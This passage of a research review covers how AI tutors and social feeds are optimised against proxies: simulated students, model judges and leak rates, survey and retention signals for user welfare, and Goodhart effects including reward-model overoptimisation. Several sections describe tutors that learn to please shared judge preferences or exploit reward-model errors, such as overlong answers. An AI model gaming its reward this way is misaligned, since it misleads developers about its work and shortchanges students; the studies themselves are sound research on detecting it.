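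He and colleagues replaced these rewards with a three-part rubric. The first part covers the form of the reply, including whether it ends in an open question to the group. The second covers how well the tutor analyses each student's reasoning and the group's shared blind spots. The third covers medical accuracy and safety. A tutor that gives away the correct diagnosis now loses points for poor teaching.

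They also added a veto that sets the tutor's reward to −15 if it makes a factual error, gives unsafe guidance or breaks the required format, however well it did otherwise. Early in training, the veto applied to 8% to 12% of the tutor's attempts. The rate later fell below 2%, although that drop includes fewer formatting errors as well as fewer medical ones.

On one set of cases, a model judge gave a tutor trained without the veto 6.92 out of 10 for professionalism and safety, compared with 8.26 for the full version. The two tutors scored almost the same for teaching strategy, at 8.30 and 8.33, so a developer who looked only at teaching strategy could easily miss the problem.

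He and colleagues also planted mistakes in 300 simulated cases to see whether the tutor could correct them. In 88.5% of cases, the simulated student admitted the mistake and revised its answer in the next message, though real students may resist correction more.

Two hundred medical students tried the tutor and rated it 8.61 out of 10 on average, slightly above the 8.42 for OpenAI's o3. The study didn't test what they had learned, and He and colleagues say longer trials are needed to measure lasting gains.

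### How realistic simulated students are

All these tutors were trained with simulated students. If a simulated student responds to hints in ways that real students don't, the tutor may learn teaching methods that work only in training.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones in mathematics tutoring conversations. Models only told to play a student did poorly, and those trained on real conversations did much better, though their performance was still limited.

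Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, went further and trained a separate model for each student. For chess, they first trained one model on 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess, so that it learned common mistakes. They then made a copy for each of 30 players and trained it on 1,000 records from that player.

The models were tested on two abilities, fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how often the model picks the move the player actually made. Responsiveness is how often it switches to the recommended move after being given advice about a mistake.

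| Simulated player | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, told to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, which predicts human moves but can't read advice | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Yang and colleagues then used StudentSim as the reward for training a chess tutor. Human experts rated the tutor as more accurate, better at guiding and more personal than it was before this training. They also preferred it to a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, which suggests that training with a more realistic simulated student produces a better tutor. Yang and colleagues call this a proof of concept and didn't test whether anyone's chess improved.

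The responsiveness score measures whether the model reaches the right move, but not whether the real player would have. In chess, a language model wrote the advice, so nobody knows how the players would have reacted to it. A simulated student that always followed good advice would score a perfect 1, though real students sometimes misread or ignore explanations. StudentSim's score of 0.91 may therefore mean that it follows advice more reliably than real students do.

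Simulated students can also be realistic on average while missing some of the ways real students behave. In *To Align Long, Plan Short*, Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built simulated students for a physics game and a pharmacy simulation and compared them with held-out data from real students. Simulated students built from only three real examples of each student type were about as realistic as those built from much more data, but they covered less of the range of real behaviour. This matters because students with rare patterns of behaviour are often the ones a tutor is supposed to help.

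Any student model that stays fixed, as in EDUARDO and the 2025 method, has a more basic limit. It improves only because it can read the conversation, and without the conversation it is exactly as it was before. It can't remember a lesson for two weeks or gradually forget it, so the reward can't include a meaningful delayed test. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that their student lacks human working memory, emotions and the misconceptions people have as they develop.

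### Judges that disagree

The measured rate of leaking depends heavily on the test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the untrained model they started from leaked the solution in 29.3% of conversations, while Macina and colleagues found a rate of 93% for the same model. In Macina and colleagues' test, a tutor trained with the 2025 method leaked in 83% of conversations, only 10 percentage points less than the untrained model.

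The two groups used different judges and allowed conversations of different lengths. Macina and colleagues also say a tutor has handed over the solution if it leaves the student only a trivial step. This is sensible, since a student who only has to add 7 and 5 at the end of a long problem hasn't solved it. But these differences mean that a tutor trained to satisfy one judge can fail badly with another, and that leak rates from different papers aren't comparable.

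*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) warns that if models from the same family play the student and judge the conversation, the tutor may learn to suit the preferences those models share. Macina and colleagues reduced this risk by using one model as the judge in training and another in testing.

### From simulation to Dutch high schools

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor on simulated students and then on real ones. They trained a small program to pick one of 20 sets of teaching instructions for the language model, depending on the subject and topic, and left the model unchanged. With one set, the tutor might break the problem into steps, and with another, it might have the student explain the topic back.

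The program's reward came from a model that checked each conversation for 14 features, such as signs of understanding or curiosity. Each feature was weighted in proportion to how closely it had correlated with learning outcomes labelled by people. With simulated students, the program scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the tutoring company's existing instructions. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

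The advantage disappeared in a live test with 359 Dutch high-school students and 656 conversations, where the program scored 0.565 and the company's instructions scored 0.569. Students went on to do practice exercises the same day after 19.1% of conversations when the program always picked the instructions it rated highest, and after 19.6% with the company's instructions.

The program sampled from its options a fifth of the time instead of always choosing the top-ranked one. Students went on to practise after 28.1% of conversations, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The program shortened longer conversations by about three turns without lowering the quality score. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the missing turns would have contained.

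Starting an exercise is a sign of engagement, so even a clear rise in exercise starts wouldn't have shown that students learned more. The trial still shows that a solid gain with simulated students can disappear with real ones.

### The ladder of evidence

Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of language-model tutors by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Their ladder has five levels:

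| Level | Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component or a single reply works as intended | 12 |
| 2 | The teaching looks good to judges | 49 |
| 3 | A student does better on a task or behaves differently | 17 |
| 4 | People learn more | 9 |
| 5 | People remember it later or apply it to something new | 1 |

Many of the studies didn't set out to measure learning, so these figures aren't a failure rate. The levels rank each study's claim, not the quality of the work. Level 3 accepts results from simulated students, so it isn't always more convincing than level 2. A careful comparison by experienced teachers may be better evidence than a simulated student that changes its answer when asked.

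Adak and colleagues put the 2025 method at level 3 and the Taipei trial at level 4. The other placements below apply their definitions to systems they didn't classify.

| System | Strongest result about learners or teaching | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 penalty method | Simulated student solves the same problem more often | 3 |
| EDUARDO | Simulated student solves a new problem more often | 3 |
| PEARL | Better marks from a model judge and from teachers | 2 |
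| StudentSim's chess tutor | Better ratings from human experts | 2 |
| ClinTutor-R1 | Simulated students correct their mistakes | 3 |
| Dutch high-school system | No clear change in how often students go on to practise | 3 |
| Taipei system | Exam scores up 0.15 SD | 4 |

EDUARDO's test uses a new problem, but it doesn't reach level 5 because no person took it.

### Tests on people

Fifteen of the 88 studies trained or optimised a tutor. Only one of those, the Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues, measured whether people learned more. It found higher exam scores, but it used the reward only to optimise the order of the exercises, so the result provides no evidence about training a tutor's replies with rewards.

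The trial suggests that a chatbot's conversations can improve without any change to the chatbot, perhaps because suitable problems lead students to ask better questions. A model judge gave higher marks to the chats of students who received problems in an adaptive order. These students also asked for explanations more often and for answers less often.

None of the newer systems in the table has a result on people's later unaided scores either. The closest is a trial of LearnLM with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports that pupils who chatted with LearnLM did at least as well on every learning outcome as those who chatted with human tutors. However, expert tutors checked each of LearnLM's messages and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. The trial also had no group using a model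 without the training for teaching, so it can't show what that training added.

Testing AI tutors on people is practical. *StudentBench* (2026) compares 12 of them by how much people's scores rise on questions from the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. People take a test, have a tutoring session, then take another test of the same length on the same concepts. One AI tutor produced gains equivalent to an expert human tutor's, at about 1/918 of the cost per point gained.

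The same approach could test a training reward. Macina and colleagues have released their trained models, so another team could randomly assign students to EDUARDO or the model it started from, then compare the two groups on a later test taken without assistance. The trial would need to be nearly as large as the one in Taipei to detect a difference of 0.15 SD.

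## Proxies for what users would endorse on reflection

No exam covers everything people want from a general feed, so a platform that aims to provide what users would endorse on reflection, rather than what satisfies them in the moment, needs a proxy for it. Companies have tried survey questions, return visits and user settings, and researchers have also tried ranking content by users' declared values. The theory behind these attempts explains when engagement fails as a proxy.

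### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may wish the host would move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes only by what guests eat will refill it either way.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. Items arrive one at a time. With probability p, which they call the feed's moreishness, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the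 time.

A session therefore has two parts. The user first sees 1/(1 − q) items, on average, that the reflective self wants, and then p/(1 − p) items that only the impulsive self wants. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its feed more moreish.

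| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions nearly triple in length while welfare falls by 90%. At 0.95, opening the app would leave the user worse off by 9, so the reflective self stays away. Engagement would climb steadily and then vanish, much as it does when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account. The longest sessions in this example, 15 items, come when welfare reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that sessions are always longest at zero welfare when only moreishness changes.

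Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0.5 and better videos raise q from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions grow from 6 items to 11 and welfare rises from 9 to 19. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish this increase from a harmful one.

Engagement can be misleading even when nobody acts on impulse. Raghavan's (2022) plain-language summary of *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. Suppose one clear video is worth 10 to this person, or 9 after subtracting 1 for the time it takes. Five confusing videos worth 2 each have the same total value but take five times as long, so the net benefit is only 5, while engagement is five times as high. Educational content is especially prone to this problem because good explanations are often short.

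The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, but someone may plan an evening of lectures, watch football instead and be glad of it the next day. Kleinberg and colleagues also don't fit the model to data, so their work shows how engagement and welfare can diverge but not how often they do.

Researchers have suggested ways for a platform to detect viewing that users would regret. It could ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. It could also turn autoplay on and see which videos people watch more. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. But the platform shouldn't aim only to minimise regretted time, because it could do that by getting people to stop using the app altogether.

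### Temptation and the cost of steering

Recommending only the most worthwhile items can also fail, because people may not choose them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes an author who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

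Their model gives each item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value the user gets from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest value of

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is the weight they give to enrichment when choosing. In this invented example, λ is 0.4.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
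| Long lecture | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Short explainer | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Celebrity clip | 2 | 10 | 6.8 |
| A different app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends the lecture, the user leaves for the other app and gets 1 point of enrichment. The celebrity clip keeps the user but provides only 2. The explainer provides 6, as long as the platform doesn't show the clip beside it.

The best recommendation depends on what else the user might do. If the alternative is revising for tomorrow's exam, which has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, its choice score is only 4.6. The user would pick any of the three videos over revision, so the platform would do best to recommend nothing.

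Anwar and colleagues prove that a simple rule is optimal in their model. In each round, the platform should recommend whatever it expects to leave the user with the most enrichment, allowing for what the user will choose. The proof assumes that the platform knows every score and how likely each outside option is. In practice it would have to estimate them, which Anwar and colleagues do by assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. Their method outperformed its competitors in simulations and on the MovieLens film ratings, but they didn't test it on live users. It suits video services better than feeds such as X, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears.

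Users can try to correct a feed themselves by refusing what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they have to look for this to be worthwhile. Suppose a user gets a reward of 10 from a lesson and 8 from a clip, but the clip holds people for longer and enough other users like it that the system shows it by default. Refusing the clip costs 8 now. If the system then switches to lessons, the user gains 2 on every later recommendation and breaks even at the fifth. In general,

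horizon needed = reward from lesson / (reward from lesson − reward from clip)

which here is 10 / (10 − 8) = 5. If the clip's reward were 9, the user would have to look ten recommendations ahead. People who don't look that far ahead keep watching the clips, and the system keeps supplying them.

A button that takes a little effort to press makes steering easier. If the clip holds viewers twice as long as the lesson and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5, because the user can signal a preference without refusing every clip. Both figures are probably optimistic, because Shirali assumes that the system identifies users' strategies perfectly and responds in the way that best serves its own objective. A real feed may not change much after one refusal.

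### Six candidate proxies

Platforms and researchers have proposed at least six kinds of proxy for reflective welfare.

| Proxy | What the platform asks or records | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item survey | Whether one video or post was worth the user's time | A judgement that a click doesn't contain | The effect of two hours of such items |
| Session or user survey | How satisfied people are with a visit or with the platform | The experience as a whole | Which items were responsible |
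| User retention | Whether people come back | Disappointment that builds up slowly | The difference between valuing an app and being hooked on it |
| Stated preference | Whether the user wants more posts like this one | A deliberate choice about the future feed | Posts that people dislike but would benefit from |
| Declared values | What matters to the user in life | Priorities that hold across situations | Whether the user wants a feed to reflect them |
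| Controls set in advance | The topics, filters or limits a user selects | A decision made before temptation arises | Most people, who never open the settings |

### Surveys about items and sessions

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 experts, most of them from large platforms. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual items. A platform can survey only a small fraction of viewers, so it trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, explaining about 4% of the variation.

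Survey wording matters a great deal. Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so asking whether a video was "worth your time" does little to distinguish a decent video from an excellent one. YouTube responded with a scale of mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People may also give different answers when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world.

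Meta uses a survey to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. It asks randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and trains a model on their answers. Previously, it used simple rules to guess interests from behaviour. When those rules identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The model also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%.

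In tests with more than 10 million users, the model increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. The better ratings show that the model did what Meta trained it to do, but they are weaker evidence that users would endorse its recommendations on reflection. A person trying to give up gambling may truthfully answer that a betting video matches their interests very well.

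A survey about a whole session could catch problems that item surveys miss. Someone might rate each of 40 videos as worth watching and still regret spending the evening on them. But answers to broad questions change very little when the ranking changes. Facebook's large 2018 ranking change, meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Only very large experiments can detect effects that small.

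Surveys give clearer results when they ask narrower questions. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't measurably change. It is therefore easier for a platform to use surveys to find and reduce particular harms than to maximise overall welfare.

### Return visits and the intention to return

Retention gives some information about what users would endorse on reflection that session length does not. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a feed that wastes people's time eventually loses them. Real users also open apps on impulse or in response to notifications, so Raghavan treats return visits as a mixture of both selves' preferences.

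Retention also takes time to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. A company that ran only two-week experiments could have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

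Meta has tried to get an earlier signal by asking people whether they will return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked viewers straight after a recommended video how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and asked separate samples two other questions, one about interests and one about whether the video was worth the viewer's time.

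They then tried to predict who would return the next day. A model that used behaviour and background data was right 78% of the time. Adding people's answers to the question about returning raised accuracy to 83%, while the other two questions made almost no difference. Among people with little recorded activity, the question about returning raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

The interest question didn't help to predict retention, even though Meta found that ranking by predicted interest increased it. Both can be true, because an answer may not identify the people who will return anyway, even if changing the feed brings more people back. As with minutes watched in the video-lesson example, comparing users can give a different result from comparing experiments.

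For the live test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict each viewer's answer for each video. The system promoted videos whose predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%). Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%, so the clearest benefit was that people saw less content they objected to.

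Bakhshi and colleagues say that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value to users. Another problem is that the question asks people to forecast their behaviour, not to judge it. Someone who stays up until 2 a.m. watching arguments about politics, and hates doing so, could honestly answer that they are very likely to return. The question is a promising proxy for retention, but it has the same weakness as retention as a proxy for welfare.

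### Ranking Twitter by what people said they wanted

Asking people which posts they want more of is a more direct approach. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports a study that recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

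Users rated the engagement feed only 0.06 SD higher than the chronological one, and for political tweets they rated it 0.18 SD lower. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent overstated how much users preferred it, particularly for politics.

The political tweets in the engagement feed expressed much more anger (0.75 SD). Across the whole feed, tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents.

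Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's top ten out of roughly 20. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the engagement feed.

However, nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. People had asked for a more pleasant feed, and this one was more pleasant partly because it showed them fewer people who disagreed with them.

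One-sidedness might not increase with a better supply of tweets. The simulation could choose from only about 20 per person, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, and few may have been civil posts from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without any increase in one-sidedness. They also cite a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. On reflection, people may endorse favouring their own political side, or at least endorse it more than favouring their own race.

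The trade-off matters for learning too. A reader who wants to understand a policy may need to read its best critics, but a feed ranked by which posts readers say they want to see more of may show those critics less often.

### Declared values

Researchers can instead ask people about values that apply well beyond social media. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users described earlier, used a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from the accounts people followed reflected their values, so the mismatch came from what the algorithm amplified.

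Replies seem to be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn a lot from these replies. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that this could be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats argue with opponents more often, but the study doesn't show which explanation is right. Because the study was observational, it also can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

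X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, broadly agreed with the diagnosis. Bier wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. X then multiplied that prediction by 15 for posts from friends, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, a company can remove much of the problem by changing how it uses one engagement signal, without asking anyone about their values.

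*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set of 19 values to rank feeds. A language model labels the values that each post expresses. Users set how much to promote or demote each value, and the system combines these weights with the labels to score the posts. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feed ranked in the usual way and ranked by values, and tried to identify the one ranked by values.

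People could tell the re-ranked feeds from X's, but this became harder as they combined more values. In 188 re-ranked feeds, the order of posts had almost no relationship to X's order. The rank correlation averaged 0.06, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship.

These results show that the controls work as intended, but not that they improve anyone's life. People can recognise a feed full of posts about caring more easily than they can tell whether they would welcome a month of it. Values are also very general. Two people who both prize independent thought may want to read about different things, and neither may want a feed that keeps praising it. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that Epstein sees a similar risk in the team's own browser extension, which re-ranks feeds by values and could end up echoing people's tastes.

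### Controls set in advance

Settings let users decide what they want to see when they can think about it, before they are tempted. Someone can block gambling videos on a Sunday afternoon and so avoid seeing them on Friday night, when they might be tempted to watch. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, only a few per cent of users touch any control over ranking apart from following accounts.

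Defaults strongly affect which settings people use. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default and let people restore them, 35% left them hidden. A setting that someone has never changed is therefore poor evidence of what they want. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them.

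A platform can learn from the few users who use its controls and apply what it learns to everyone. Facebook trained a model on "lightweight" negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used the model's predictions in ranking. Ratings on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. However, the users who click may not be typical, and some report or hide posts strategically to reduce the posts' reach.

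### Why the known proxies also raise retention

Meta's interest survey and its question about returning both increased retention. But companies choose which proxies to deploy and which to write about, and this choice alone could make it look as if what is good for users is also good for the platform.

Suppose a company tries 20 survey questions as ranking signals. Ten raise retention and ten lower it, and in each set of ten, five improve reflective welfare. The company deploys the ten that raise retention and publishes papers about them. Readers see only proxies that didn't hurt the business. They don't see the five that would have improved welfare but lowered retention, and they can't tell which five of the published ones don't improve welfare.

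The numbers in this example are invented, but companies do select survey questions that are associated with retention. Meta reports that every use of the interest model it tested and deployed improved its main measures of retention. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict return visits. At the workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention and that others were not, depending on the wording. Companies have mostly not published the questions that lacked this association.

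The published results may still be true. Removing posts that people report or dislike can plausibly help both users and platforms, and platforms also accept some short-term losses to satisfy advertisers, regulators or their own staff. But the published results can't show how often users' considered interests conflict with retention. Outside researchers, such as those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, are better placed to study these conflicts because they can publish results for changes that no company would want to deploy.

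### What assistant developers say they want

Companies that make AI assistants describe goals close to what users would endorse on reflection. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares more about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a statement of the character it wants its Claude models to have. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person is, someone people return to for the value they get and not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If that person had said they wanted to improve their skills, just giving them the code could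 be a poor response.

That distinction is useful for tutoring because it makes the right kind of help depend on what the person is trying to achieve. OpenAI's test of whether people did what they came for is less helpful for a student who came to finish their homework. These are also statements of intent, and a developer still has to find a measurable signal of what users would endorse on reflection before it can train a model on that signal.

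### Whether any of these proxies tracks learning

None of the studies of feeds in this section tested what people knew afterwards. The closest evidence comes from Bakhshi and colleagues, who compared their three questions across topics. For videos on subjects such as learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, people's intention to return correlated at 0.69 on average with whether they found videos worth their time, and at 0.55 with whether videos matched their interests. For celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was lower for time well spent (0.51) than for matching interests (0.65). Viewers apparently judge educational videos more by their usefulness, but all three answers are opinions given straight after watching. Students in the Harvard experiment also gave their opinions straight after class, and they rated the less effective class higher.

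Other signals relate to learning but don't measure whether people learned anything. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in ranking, but this doesn't measure what readers learn from the post. In Facebook's test of negative feedback, ratings of whether posts helped people to understand political issues rose by 3.9%, but nobody checked whether those people understood the issues any better.

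Retention may even fall when users learn what they need. A person who watches one good video about a dripping tap, fixes the tap and closes the app has learned something and has less reason to return.

Declared goals and controls set in advance could help a platform determine what to teach and what to test. For example, a user might choose "Spanish, 20 minutes a day", though the platform would still have to design the test.

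A platform could find out which survey question best predicts learning by adding the candidate questions to the show-or-skip experiment described earlier, which tests users a week later. For each video, the platform would compare the average survey rating with the gain in correct answers. If viewers rate one video 4.6 and it raises correct answers by 2 percentage points, while another gets 4.1 and raises them by 12, the rating ranks the two videos in the wrong order. Comparing a few hundred videos would show whether "worth your time", the intention to return or some new question, such as "Could you explain this to a friend?", best matches the gains.

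## What happens when a proxy is optimised, and which safeguards help

A survey question or quiz may track learning well across a few hundred existing videos, but stop tracking it once a platform promotes whatever scores highest. A designer can predict part of this loss with simple arithmetic. The rest comes from unusual items, mistaken ideas about cause and effect, and people who change their behaviour to raise the score.

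### Choosing the best of 100 lessons

Suppose a company has 100 lessons on compound interest and wants to give everyone the lesson that teaches the most. Delayed tests of all 100 would cost too much, so the company picks the lesson with the highest average score on a quiz taken right after the lesson.

Both quiz scores and learning gains can be expressed in standard deviations (SD) above or below the average lesson. An SD here is the spread among lessons, not among students. If both follow bell curves, then

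expected learning gain = ρ × quiz score

where ρ is the correlation between them across lessons. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 SD above the mean. If ρ is 0.5, the winning lesson therefore beats the average lesson by about 1.25 SD. If ρ is −0.2, perhaps because the easiest lessons get the best quiz scores and students soon forget them, the winner is about 0.5 SD worse than average. The company would do better to pick a lesson at random.

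In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodharting, and all of them could affect this company:

- Regressional: quiz scores partly reflect luck and other things besides learning, so the top lesson is usually a lucky one. It leads by 2.51 SD on the quiz but by only 1.25 SD on learning.
- Extremal: the quiz works for ordinary lessons but fails for very unusual ones, which are the ones most likely to come top.
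- Causal: lessons with long introductions get high scores because keen students choose them. The company adds long introductions to its other lessons, and nobody learns any more.
- Adversarial: authors whose pay depends on quiz scores start putting the answers in their lessons.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat. A basketball team that drafts on height alone will get players who are worse than their height suggests, but it can allow for this in its forecasts. The company can likewise expect a gain of 1.25 SD instead of 2.51. This correction doesn't change which lesson it should choose.

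### Why a correlation can fail at the extremes

If regressional Goodharting is the only problem, choosing from more lessons always helps. The top-scoring lesson out of 1,000 would beat the average by 1.62 SD. But if even a few lessons are strange, choosing from more lessons no longer always helps.

Suppose one lesson in 100 gives students the quiz answers. It scores 5 SD above average on the quiz but teaches 1 SD less than average. The other lessons keep the original correlation of 0.5. The table shows how much the winning lesson teaches, on average, compared with an ordinary one.

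| Lessons compared | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation −0.2 | Correlation 0.5, but 1% read out the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 SD | −0.31 SD | 0.60 SD |
| 100 | 1.25 SD | −0.50 SD | −0.18 SD |
| 1,000 | 1.62 SD | −0.65 SD | −1.00 SD |

A set of ten lessons has a 10% chance of including one that reads out the answers. A set of 100 has a 63% chance, and a set of 1,000 almost certainly includes one, which then gets the highest quiz score. The correlation between quiz scores and learning across all lessons would still be 0.40, so a company that checked only the correlation would be reassured.

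El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of optimising a proxy depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve, optimising the proxy can become counterproductive. They call the Goodhart effect weak if further optimisation is useless and strong if it does harm.

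Feeds and AI tutors are especially exposed to this problem because they choose from so many options. A feed may rank millions of videos, and a language model can write an almost unlimited number of replies, so even a very rare kind of bad video or reply can score highest.

### Measured curves of over-optimisation

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns from comparisons of replies to predict which ones people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised against such a proxy.

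Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, because asking people about every reply would have been too expensive. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised replies for the small models' scores and used the large model to score the same replies. They called the large model's score the gold score and treated it as the true goal.

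One method of optimisation was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n replies and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from what the model would normally write. The number α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

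| Replies compared (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises throughout this table, so a developer who looked only at it would never see a reason to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still worked when they tested it at n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, but it followed a different formula, d × (α − β log d).

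Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodharting for the fall in the gold score. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any it learned from. The team had seen this happen in other experiments. A tutor trained this way might give a very long answer to a simple question. Bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy.

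Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't noticeably worsen the problem, although the experiment compared only two sizes.

The curves show how a proxy's scores diverge from its judge's, but they don't test whether the judge's scores reflect what people need. A tutor trained on a model's ratings of teaching quality might exploit errors in the reward model, and the ratings themselves might be wrong about what helps students learn.

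Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern when developers trained language models directly on preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't fix it and may have made it worse.

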